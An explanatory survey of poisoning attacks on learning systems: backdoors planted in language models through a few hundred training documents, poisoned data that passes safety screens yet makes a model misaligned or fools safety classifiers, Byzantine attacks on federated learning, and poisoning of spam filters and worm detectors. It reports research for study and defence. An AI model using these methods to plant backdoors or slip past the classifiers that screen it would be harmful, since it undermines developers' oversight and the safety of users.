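Language models learn from public text, so strangers can add to their training data much as spammers can add to a spam filter's. Experimenters usually try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor, just as false sensor reports went unnoticed when they made no difference until a target appeared.

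Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to attack a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

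One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If poisoning had required a fixed percentage of the training text, larger training sets would have made it harder.

This result is compatible with the theorems in which damage depends on the corrupted share of the data. Those theorems concern errors on the kinds of input that honest people supply, and an unusual trigger hardly ever occurs in honest text. However much clean text the developers add, very little of it counteracts the poison. This is probably the same effect that makes a rare word in a spam filter easy to poison, although Souly and colleagues did not test that explanation.

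They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

However, a backdoor may not last. In another experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In its own account of the work, Anthropic adds that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also considers getting chosen text into a training set a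 greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed.

Developers can screen training data before using them, but harmful data do not always look harmful. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In related work from July 2025, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a misaligned model wrote reasoning that looked acceptable, and training on it made another model misaligned. The blog also lists an April 2026 study of poisoned safety classifiers, the detectors that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The study covers the conditions under which testers who see only a detector's verdicts would miss a backdoor in it.

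Screening is harder still if the harm depends on what else is in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a poison. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

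Clarke and colleagues suggest that training could link the German habit to either of two things the poisoned examples share, the task of listing numbers and the name Michael. On their account, training on the poisoned examples alone mostly links the habit to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, so adding them leads training to link the habit to the name instead.

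The effect also occurs outside language models and extends to misaligned behaviour. A visual trigger made a small classifier of handwritten digits misread 9.8% of certain test digits when the training set contained the poison without the matching clean examples. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised this to 60.5%. In a test with examples of a model gaming its assigned tasks, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present but did not change it under a normal prompt.

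Clean data are not always necessary, since another model, trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, answered in German 74% of the time in one run. They don't always help the attacker either, because clean examples of an unrelated kind weakened the effect. In any case, the attack needed some minimum number of poisoned examples. But a developer who checked the 5,000 lists by training a trial model on them alone would have found nothing wrong, and could then have activated the backdoor by adding them to a larger set of clean lists.

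## Experiments on shared training with colluding participants

In federated learning, many participants train one model together but keep their data to themselves. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) mentions keyboard prediction on phones and remote medical diagnosis among the uses of this kind of training. The server that coordinates the training sees only the changes participants propose, so it cannot inspect the data as a developer can when training a language model on public text. An attacker who controls some of the participants can ignore the training data and send whatever numbers do the most harm.

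### A round of shared training

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe a round of training in these steps:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant adjusts the model in small steps that reduce its errors on the participant's own data.
3. Each participant sends back the difference between the adjusted model and the one it received.
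4. The server averages these differences, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

Many experiments use a simpler version in which each participant sends a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the error would rise if each model parameter increased. The server then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Both kinds of message are updates, and much the same attacks work on either.

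Suppose five honest participants propose to change one parameter by 1.4, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, which average 2.0. A sixth participant, who wants to move the parameter just as far in the wrong direction, sends −22, so the six numbers add up to −12 and average −2.0. A single attacker can do this to every parameter at once, however many honest participants there are. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) reports that Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that all weighted averages share this flaw.

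### Rules that look for the middle

The usual defence is to replace the average with an aggregation rule that resists extreme values. Suppose a second dishonest participant joins the group and also sends −22.

| Aggregation rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all seven numbers and divides by seven | −4.9 |
| Median | Takes the middle number | 1.9 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two highest and two lowest, then averages the rest | 1.8 |
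| Krum | Picks the number closest to its nearest neighbours | 2.2 |

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates, whereas the median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. If *n* participants include at most *f* liars, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest total. In this example, the server uses three neighbours for each number. The total for 2.2 is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22, while each liar's total is over 1,000. Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 participants, and the operator has to choose *f* in advance.

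A more direct method would be to find the most tightly clustered group of *n* − *f* updates and average them. But El Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that with 57 participants, 27 of them liars, a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for a single round.

These rules can reduce accuracy even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of an odd number of honest values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, they made each digit half as common as the one before. The median and Krum never exceeded 75% accuracy, the share of the data made up by the two most common digits, because they discarded updates about rare digits as outliers. The trimmed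 mean did not have this limit.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) measures how far such rules can go wrong. Its robustness coefficient is the worst-case ratio of the squared error of a rule's output to the squared spread of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues prove that when *f* of *n* participants lie, no rule can have a coefficient below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). If 20% of the participants lie, the error under any rule can therefore reach at least 0.58 times the honest spread. If 24 out of 50 lie, it can reach 3.5 times the spread. For 20%, they guarantee that Krum's error is at most 2.8 times the spread. MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals instead of adopting one. The paper gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with a guaranteed error of at most 2.1 times the spread at its best setting.

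### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

All these guarantees are relative to the spread of the honest updates, so an attacker has most freedom when honest participants disagree. El Mhamdi and colleagues used this against rules that measure distance. In a model with a million parameters, suppose honest updates typically deviate from their mean by one unit in each parameter. Each then lies about 1,000 units from the mean, because small deviations add up over many dimensions. The liars send

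*B* = honest mean + *γE*,

where *E* is 1 for a single parameter and 0 for all the others. They use the largest *γ* with which the rule still selects *B*, which is of the order of 1,000 units here. A rule such as Krum sees only the total distance, so it can't distinguish a small disagreement about every parameter from an enormous one about a single parameter.

The colluding participants can estimate the mean of the honest participants' updates from their own data, so they don't need to spy on anyone. In experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the resulting models ranged from mediocre to useless, depending on how large a step the server took each round.

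El Mhamdi and colleagues also proposed a defence, Bulyan. From *n* updates, of which up to *f* may be malicious, it selects *n* − 2*f* by repeatedly applying a rule such as Krum. For each parameter, it then averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to their median, which excludes the enormous value. Bulyan requires at least 4*f* + 3 participants, so fewer than a quarter may be malicious.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, instead changed every parameter by a small amount. Their attack aims to make the liars' value the median. With 50 participants, 24 of them corrupt, a majority is 26. The liars all send the same value and need two honest participants whose values happen to lie even further out. The number of these supporters is

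*s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *m*,

where *m* is the number of liars and the brackets mean rounding down. If honest values follow a bell curve, the preprint's formula chooses the largest *z* for which a share of less than (*n* − *s*)/*n* lies below *z* standard deviations. Here the share is 48/50 = 0.96, so *z* is 1.75. For every parameter, the liars then send

honest mean − *z* × honest standard deviation.

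The preprint has a plus sign, which makes no difference to the calculation because the bell curve is symmetric.

The preprint's formula slightly overestimates how far the colluding participants can deviate. It counts all 50 participants, but the two supporters must come from the 26 honest ones, and on average only about one of those falls beyond 1.75 standard deviations. Özfatura and colleagues give the share as (*n* − *m* − *s*)/(*n* − *m*), which is 24/26 here. This lowers *z* to 1.43, and on average two honest participants fall beyond that distance. A reviewer of the conference version, *A Little Is Enough* (NeurIPS 2019), gave the same fraction.

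The experiments used 51 participants. The model reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Baruch and colleagues then corrupted 20% of the participants and set *z* to 1.

| Aggregation rule | Share of accuracy lost | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the false update. The colluding fifth of the participants shifted the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas Krum could select the false update and apply it in full.

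Krum chooses the false update because the liars' updates are identical. Suppose honest deviations are independent, and let a distance of one standard deviation in every parameter count as 1 when squared. The squared distance is then 2 between two honest updates, 2 between an honest update and a false one with *z* = 1, and 0 between two false ones. With 51 participants, including ten liars, Krum adds up the 39 smallest squared distances for each update and chooses the update with the lowest total. An honest update scores 39 × 2 = 78, while a false one scores 9 × 0 + 30 × 2 = 60. Even when liars made up only 5% of the participants, they reduced Krum's accuracy by a third.

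Most of these experiments did not use the *z* that the formula gives. On MNIST, Baruch and colleagues corrupted 12 of the 51 participants and set *z* to 1.5, which they described as a cautious reduction from 1.75. But 1.75 was the figure for 24 corrupted participants out of 50. For 12 out of 51, the preprint's formula gives 0.6 and the corrected one 0.36. At 1.5, twelve corrupted participants are too few to set the median themselves, but they still shift it by about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.36 by which they shift the average. The experiments show that moderate lies are harmful, but the argument about controlling the median doesn't fully explain the damage.

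An operator can't simply go back to averaging, because the attacker can have one participant send huge values like the −22 above and use the others for the subtle attack.

The same freedom also lets attackers plant a backdoor. Using 12 of the 51 participants, Baruch and colleagues trained models to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. They kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On MNIST, the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked between 81% and 95% of the time, but ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. Against plain averaging, the trigger worked only 7% of the time on CIFAR-10, but a stronger version of the attack succeeded every time on MNIST.

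One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments oversimplified because they covered three models on small data sets with one fixed set-up. The reviewer also noted that the paper had not considered DRACO, a defence in which several participants calculate the same gradients so that the server can correct false ones. DRACO suits a data centre, where the operator decides who processes which data. Karimireddy and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to federated learning, where only the owner of the data can calculate gradients from it.

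### Inner product manipulation

An attacker can also target the condition that makes training work. Each step reduces the error only if the combined gradient points roughly the same way as the honest mean, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is positive. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta designed an attack to make the inner product negative. According to Özfatura and colleagues, the colluding participants send −*ε* times the honest mean, with *ε* small enough to avoid suspicion.

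This attack is weak against plain averaging. If 11 of 25 participants collude and *ε* is 0.1, the average is (14 − 1.1)/25, or about 0.52, times the honest mean, so the model still moves in the right direction at about half speed. The colluders would need an *ε* above 14/11, or about 1.27, to reverse the average.

A rule that selects a central update is more vulnerable. Suppose the honest mean has length 1 and a typical honest update lies 10 units from it. The false update lies only 1.1 units from the mean, which makes it more central than any honest one. Krum will probably select it, and the model will take a small step backwards. The attack gets easier late in training, when the honest mean shrinks towards zero but the participants' updates still differ. However, the false update points in exactly the opposite direction to the honest mean, so a server that compares directions instead of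 distances can detect it.

### Small biases that add up

None of these subtle attacks does much harm in a single round. Özfatura and colleagues tested whether the damage accumulates by having the liars in the *A Little Is Enough* attack add the lie in one round and subtract it in the next. Each false update was as large as before, but with the trimmed mean as the defence, the model trained as if nobody had attacked. In the ordinary version of the attack, the lies in successive rounds point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means identical directions). The attackers don't have to plan this, because the lie depends on the standard deviations of the honest updates, which change slowly.

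Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules without memory can't stop a lasting bias. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if somebody shuffled the participants' names in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method, there is a learning problem on which its final error is at least of the order of

*δσ*²/*μ*,

where *δ* is the corrupted share, *σ*² the variance of the honest gradients and *μ* a measure of how sharply the error curves around its minimum. More rounds of training don't reduce this error.

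Shuffling hides whether the same participants send the unusual values in every round. For example, about ten of 100 participants might send the value 10 in each round while the others send 0. The ten may be liars, in which case the true mean is 0. Or everyone may be honest, with each participant having a one-in-ten chance of drawing data that give the value 10, in which case the true mean is 1. If the server uses only one round at a time, it has to guess, as the spam filter in Kearns and Li's proof did. If it also records who sent each value, it can check whether the same ten participants send the high value every time.

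Their remedy, worker momentum, provides memory without keeping a file on anyone. Each participant sends a running average of its own gradients,

new average = (1 − *β*) × new gradient + *β* × old average,

where *β* is a number such as 0.9. If honest gradients vary independently around a steady mean, this reduces their spread to about 23% of its former size. A constant bias doesn't shrink. A liar who used to sit an inconspicuous 1.5 standard deviations from the mean now sits 6.5 of the new, smaller ones away, and has to cut the bias by more than three quarters to blend in again. Liars don't have to compute honest averages, but momentum leaves them less variation to hide in.

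Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result *v* and moves it towards each participant's message *m*, but never by more than a set distance *τ* per participant:

new result = *v* + average of (*m* − *v*) × min(1, *τ*/|*m* − *v*|).

With 25 participants, five liars can therefore move the result by at most *τ*/5, whatever they send. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of participants corrupted (44% for inner product manipulation), the combination gave the best results in almost every case, close to those of training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers corrupted shares only up to 10% and gives a very loose limit on the error, so these results don't exclude a better attack.

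Özfatura and colleagues then devised a better attack on centred clipping. Earlier attacks place false updates near the current honest mean, but centred clipping measures distances from the previous round's result. The server sends out the new model every round, so anyone who knows the step size can calculate that result. The colluding participants start from it and add a perturbation at right angles to it, small enough to avoid clipping. Because momentum keeps successive results similar, the perturbations also stay similar and accumulate in the result from which the server measures the next round's distances.

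In one setting, the false messages had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the previous result, while the honest consensus had only 0.2, so the honest participants looked like the outliers. The attack reduced the accuracy of models protected by centred clipping and other rules by up to 33%. Özfatura and colleagues' defence clips the participants' messages in groups, measuring each group from a point that depends on the groups before it, so the colluding participants can't easily predict that point.

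### Liars who wait, and liars who change places

A sensor with a long record of accurate reports could exploit that record to send a burst of false ones. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attacker in shared training. Three of 20 participants behave honestly for the first 50 of 1,500 iterations and then send −2 times the average honest gradient.

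Behaving honestly at first should help an attacker little against worker momentum or centred clipping, because neither gives a participant credit for past conduct. Even if the attacker computed its running average honestly with *β* = 0.9, gradients more than ten rounds old would make up only about 35% of it. Waiting before attacking would help more against defences that score each participant's reputation. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a method that removes suspects, either permanently or until the next period starts. They call permanent removal a high risk, while clearing the list of suspects at fixed times requires a careful choice of period.

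The theorem about memory assumes that the same participants are corrupt throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the corrupt participants can change every round, the limit applies to methods with memory too, and no method can reach the optimum. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, so that one attacker can't keep appearing under new names. This doesn't help if the attacker breaks into different registered machines at different times.

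Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, study the cases in between, such as occasional malfunctions and attacks that last a limited time. Their method, DynaBRO, tolerates changes in which machines are corrupt, as long as the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If that number is on the order of the square root of the number of rounds, about 100 in 10,000, the model improves almost as fast as it would under the best known methods with a fixed set of corrupt machines. DynaBRO also adjusts the server's step size during training, so the operator doesn't need to know what share of the participants is corrupt. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes machines every round.

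### Defences in 2026

Much of the recent work deals with honest participants whose data differ. A phone whose owner writes in a rare language sends unusual updates, and a rule that discards outliers will discard them. Momentum can't average these differences away, because they persist from round to round, as an attacker's bias does. Two common remedies change the updates before the robust rule combines them. Bucketing averages the updates within small groups of participants, and nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of those most similar to it.

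Bolatov and colleagues combine nearest-neighbour mixing with momentum and a server that takes steps of a fixed length, regardless of the size of the combined update. They prove that the remaining gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, shrinks over time to at most 4*κζ*, where *κ* measures the weakness of the aggregation rule and *ζ* measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The proof covers colluding attackers who know every honest update and can send anything. The limit falls to zero if all participants have similar data, but otherwise longer training doesn't remove it.

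The experiments cover much less than the proof. Besides the attackers who start honestly, Bolatov and colleagues tried participants who reverse their gradients, participants who train on false labels, and *A Little Is Enough* with *z* = 1. None of these attacks uses knowledge of the new method. Even *A Little Is Enough* is not fitted to the set-up, because the corrected formula would give a *z* of about 0.07 for three liars among 20 participants. An attacker who knew that the server always takes full-length steps might save the lies for moments when honest updates nearly cancel out, since a small bias could then decide the direction. The theorem limits the harm from such an attack, but the experiments don't measure how close it would come to that limit.

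Xiao and colleagues give the server a small set of checked data. Each round, the server uses it to calculate a trusted direction and turns the participants' updates towards that direction, correcting more strongly those that deviate more. This can work even if most participants lie, which is impossible for any rule based on the middle of the updates. But it makes the checked data a target, and Özfatura and colleagues object to an earlier defence of this type because privacy may prevent the server from holding such data.

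Xiao and colleagues list Min-Max and Min-Sum among common attacks. In both, the liars measure the distances between honest updates and choose the largest lie that keeps their own update within the normal range. These attacks adapt to the honest participants in each round, but their design stays the same whatever the defence.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) extends memory and clipping to training where participants save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of each message. The method applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance compared with applying it once. Its guarantee covers colluding liars who know all the messages and the server's rule, as long as they are fewer than half of the participants.

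*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that clipping can protect training when only some participants take part in each round. If 20% of all participants are corrupt and the server randomly picks five per round, they form a majority in about 6% of rounds. Clipping limits the damage in such a round, while a median fails completely.

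The choice of which participants to corrupt can also make a defence look better than it is. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) studies networks without a server, in which each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours. Earlier experiments mostly placed the corrupt participants at random or ad hoc. Suppose five participants form a line and each gives a neighbour the usual weight of one third. Moving a corrupt participant from the end to the middle raises the number of honest participants it influences in the first round from one to two, which doubles their average exposure.

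Gabrielli and Tolomei add up this exposure over all rounds and choose the group of colluding participants with the highest total. Placing colluders this way made attacks more damaging on six kinds of network and stayed effective when participants used robust rules. With a central server, placement makes no such difference because every participant is one step from all the others.

An attack designed for one defence, like the one on centred clipping, is a harder test than the standard list of attacks. Even a well-designed attack can look weak if the experimenter puts it in the wrong place.

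### How many participants an attacker can control

Experiments in this field typically corrupt 15% to 45% of participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that attackers of real production systems could control only a far smaller share. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation.

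The objection is strongest for systems that run on phones. To control 20% of a million phones, an attacker needs 200,000 of them and has to make each one send false updates. Suppose the attacker controls 1,000 phones, or 0.1%, and the server picks 100 phones per round. About 90% of rounds then include none of the attacker's phones, and only about one round in 200 includes more than one. The attacker can't control a median with phones that are so rarely in the same round. A steady bias also has little chance to build up, because the rounds without false updates keep correcting it.

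Even at this share, the operator needs some defence, because one round in ten includes a liar and a single liar can control a plain average. Clipping would limit that liar's effect on the result to a hundredth of *τ*. The low share is therefore a reason to prefer clipping or another simple rule to an elaborate one.

The argument also depends on how hard it is to join. If anyone can register as many participants as they like, an attacker needs accounts rather than phones, and may be able to afford 20% of the participants. Karimireddy and colleagues propose checking identities in advance, which would make false participants expensive again.

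If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupt hospital is 10% of the participants and two are 20%, the share used in many of the experiments. The server may also call on every hospital in every round, in which case the corrupt ones always take part together. But the hospitals know one another and can investigate or exclude a member in ways that a server with a million anonymous phones can't. In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer suggested that a company might have a motive to sabotage a competitor's training, but asked whether the participants in current systems were all trusted anyway.

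## Experiments on provoked false alarms

Most of the attackers described so far wanted a detector to miss something or a shared model to learn badly. The "Nuisance" adversary in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* instead sets off alarms until administrators disable or ignore them.

The paper came out of LOCKSS, a network of machines in about 50 libraries that preserves academic journals published on the web. Its designers assumed that an attacker might control a million hijacked computers for four days. They doubted that any system could withstand that unharmed, so they proposed slowing the damage to give people time to intervene. This plan works only if people still respond to the alarms, so a nuisance attacker threatens it. The paper describes such an attacker but includes no experiment with one.

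An attacker can benefit from false alarms in three ways. Users may switch the detector off, which lets everything through. The detector may stay on but block a target the attacker has chosen, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Or people may disbelieve a later alarm about a real attack. Experiments on machines can measure how much a detector blocks, but only experiments with people can establish whether they switch it off or stop believing it.

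### How a spam filter learns to distrust ordinary words

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes to obtain the first two payoffs. Their attacker can choose the body of an email but not its headers. Every attack email enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means spam. If a word appears in a share *p* of the spam and a share *q* of the legitimate mail in the training set, its raw score is

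*p* / (*p* + *q*).

A raw score that rests on one or two messages is unreliable, so the filter blends it with a default value. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the final score as

(*s* × *b* + *n* × raw score) / (*s* + *n*),

where *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *b* is the score the filter assumes for an unknown word, and *s* is the weight it gives to that assumption.

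If *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, a filter trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages gives a score of 0.08 to a rare word that has appeared in five legitimate messages and no spam. If 101 attack emails contain the word, retraining raises its score to 0.95. If the same emails contain a common word that has appeared in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

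SpamBayes classifies a message using at most 150 of the words in it, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the combined score is below 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Huang and colleagues explain that most words in a language are rare. Any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next message, but most messages contain several, so an attacker who poisons thousands of rare words at once can affect nearly every message. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so the ideal attack email would contain every word that might occur in legitimate mail.

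### The dictionary attack

Nobody could send that ideal email, but an email containing a whole dictionary comes close. Nelson and colleagues filled one version of their attack email with the 98,568 words of Aspell, an English spelling dictionary, and another with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack for comparison. For the tests, they drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on messages from the energy company Enron.

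The Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training set. The Aspell version did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in real messages. Barreno tested contamination levels from 0.1% to 10% and judged the filter unusable at 1% with either dictionary.

Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination:

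| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

With the Usenet version, the user now lost 53% of legitimate mail, counting messages labeled "unsure" as lost. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label nearly as bad as a false alarm, because the user has to look through those messages by hand. It is not clear why the loss is so much higher than 36%, since Barreno had found little difference between inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

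The filter also caught more spam after the attack than before it. An operator who only checked how much spam got through would have concluded that the latest retraining had improved the filter.

The attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% contamination, the Usenet emails contain 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attacker then supplies 2% of the messages but about 86% of the words, and each attack email is roughly 300 times as long as an ordinary one. A recipient may well notice such an odd email, but will then mark it as spam, as the attacker intends.

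A limit on length would force the attacker to send more emails. If the filter refused to train on emails with more than 5,000 different words, the attacker would have to spread the Usenet list over 18 emails. Poisoning every word 101 times would take about 1,800 emails, or 15% of the training set. The attacker could respond with a shorter list, and Huang and colleagues say that a smaller dictionary of well-chosen words can be at least as effective. A list of 25,000 words would take about 500 emails under the same limit, or 5% of the training set.

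### The focused attack

A dictionary attack may lead users to turn off the filter, but an attacker who wants to block one particular message needs it to stay on. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the customer. The contractor sends the customer spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After retraining, the filter is likely to treat the bid as spam.

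Such an attack can go unnoticed because other mail still arrives normally. Users seldom open their spam folder, so they may never learn that a bid came in. They then can't correct the filter's mistake, whereas they would probably mark spam that reached their inbox.

To test the attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and let the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. They sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages. (This is 6% of the training set, although the paper reports 16%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Partial guesses were enough because the spam scores of words in the attack emails rose far more than the scores of other words fell.

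With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified 32% of the targets, while Barreno's thesis reports nearly 100% under the same conditions. In later experiments by Barreno and colleagues, at half that level of contamination, the filter labelled 23% of targets spam and 71% unsure, which fits the thesis better. The 32% figure may count only the targets labelled spam.

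### Reject On Negative Impact

The main defence that the Berkeley researchers tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message would affect the filter before the filter is trained on it. The defender trains two copies of the filter on the same small sample of mail, one with the new message and one without. Both copies then classify a quiz set of messages whose labels are known. If the copy trained with the new message does much worse, the defender discards that message.

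In the 2010 version, each sample and each quiz set had 100 messages, and the defender averaged the results over three such pairs. A single message has far more influence on a sample of 100 than on an inbox of 10,000, so its effect is easy to measure. To set the threshold for harm, the defender ran the same test on 50 ordinary messages. A new message failed if its effect on accuracy, for either spam or legitimate mail, was more than three standard deviations worse than the median of those 50.

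RONI rejected every dictionary email. After it had cleaned the training set, the filter correctly labelled 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam, whichever dictionary the attacker had used. RONI also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without an attack, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 97% to 95% but raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary spam confuses the filter more than it helps.

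The defence did much worse against focused attacks:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets labelled legitimate without RONI | Targets labelled legitimate with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A focused attack email makes the filter more likely to misclassify a particular message that hasn't arrived yet. RONI compares copies of the filter trained with and without the attack email, but it tests them on past mail, which may have little in common with the future message, so both copies perform about equally well. Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target message, RONI caught only a quarter of the attack emails.

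Testing every message also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments, although the researchers had not optimised their program. The defender needs clean, correctly labelled mail to start from. Because RONI tests messages one at a time, an attacker could try shortening the dictionary until no single email did enough harm to fail the test, but would then need more emails, as with a limit on length.

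### Worm signatures that block legitimate traffic

Attackers can similarly cause programs that learn to recognise computer worms to flag legitimate traffic. Polygraph's scoring method rates strings by how much more often they occur in worms than in normal traffic. It resisted red herrings that never occurred in normal traffic, but the correlated outlier attack by Newsome and colleagues uses strings that do occur there.

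Suppose ten strings always appear together in a certain kind of request, which makes up 5% of normal traffic. The worm's author puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm copies and 5% of normal messages, so Polygraph treats each one as evidence of a worm and multiplies the score of any message containing it by six. A normal request with all ten strings gets a score of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

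A worm copy contains only three of these strings, which give a score of 6³ = 216, but it also contains the strings that its break-in requires. If Polygraph estimates that one normal message in 100,000 contains those, they multiply the score by 100,000, to about 22 million. The normal requests therefore score higher than the worm. If the alarm threshold is low enough to catch any copy of the worm, Polygraph also blocks 5% of normal traffic. If the threshold is higher, the worm gets through every time.

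In general, the attack works if

(*β*/*f*)^[*α*(1 − *β*)] ≥ 1/*w*,

where *α* is the number of added strings, *β* the share of them in each worm copy, *f* their frequency in normal traffic, and *w* the estimated share of normal messages that contain the strings the break-in requires. It also requires *f* to be smaller than *β*, or Polygraph would ignore the added strings. In the example, the left side is 6⁷, or about 280,000, and the right side is 100,000. Capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help, because they confirm the same frequencies.

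The attack gets easier if the attacker can also add fake worms to the pool from which Polygraph learns. If half of the pool is fakes containing all ten strings, the real worm doesn't need to contain any of those strings. The attack then works even if only one normal message in 20 billion contains the strings required for the break-in.

Newsome and colleagues derived these conditions mathematically and plotted the values that satisfy them. Barreno notes that they did not run the correlated outlier attack against a real system. A worm's author would have to guess how often the chosen strings occur in traffic that only the defender can see, although the formula leaves a lot of room for error.

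*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes a simpler weakness in the worm blocker Autograph. An attacker can use imitations of legitimate requests to train Autograph to block the real ones. A single machine can therefore cut off a service without flooding it.

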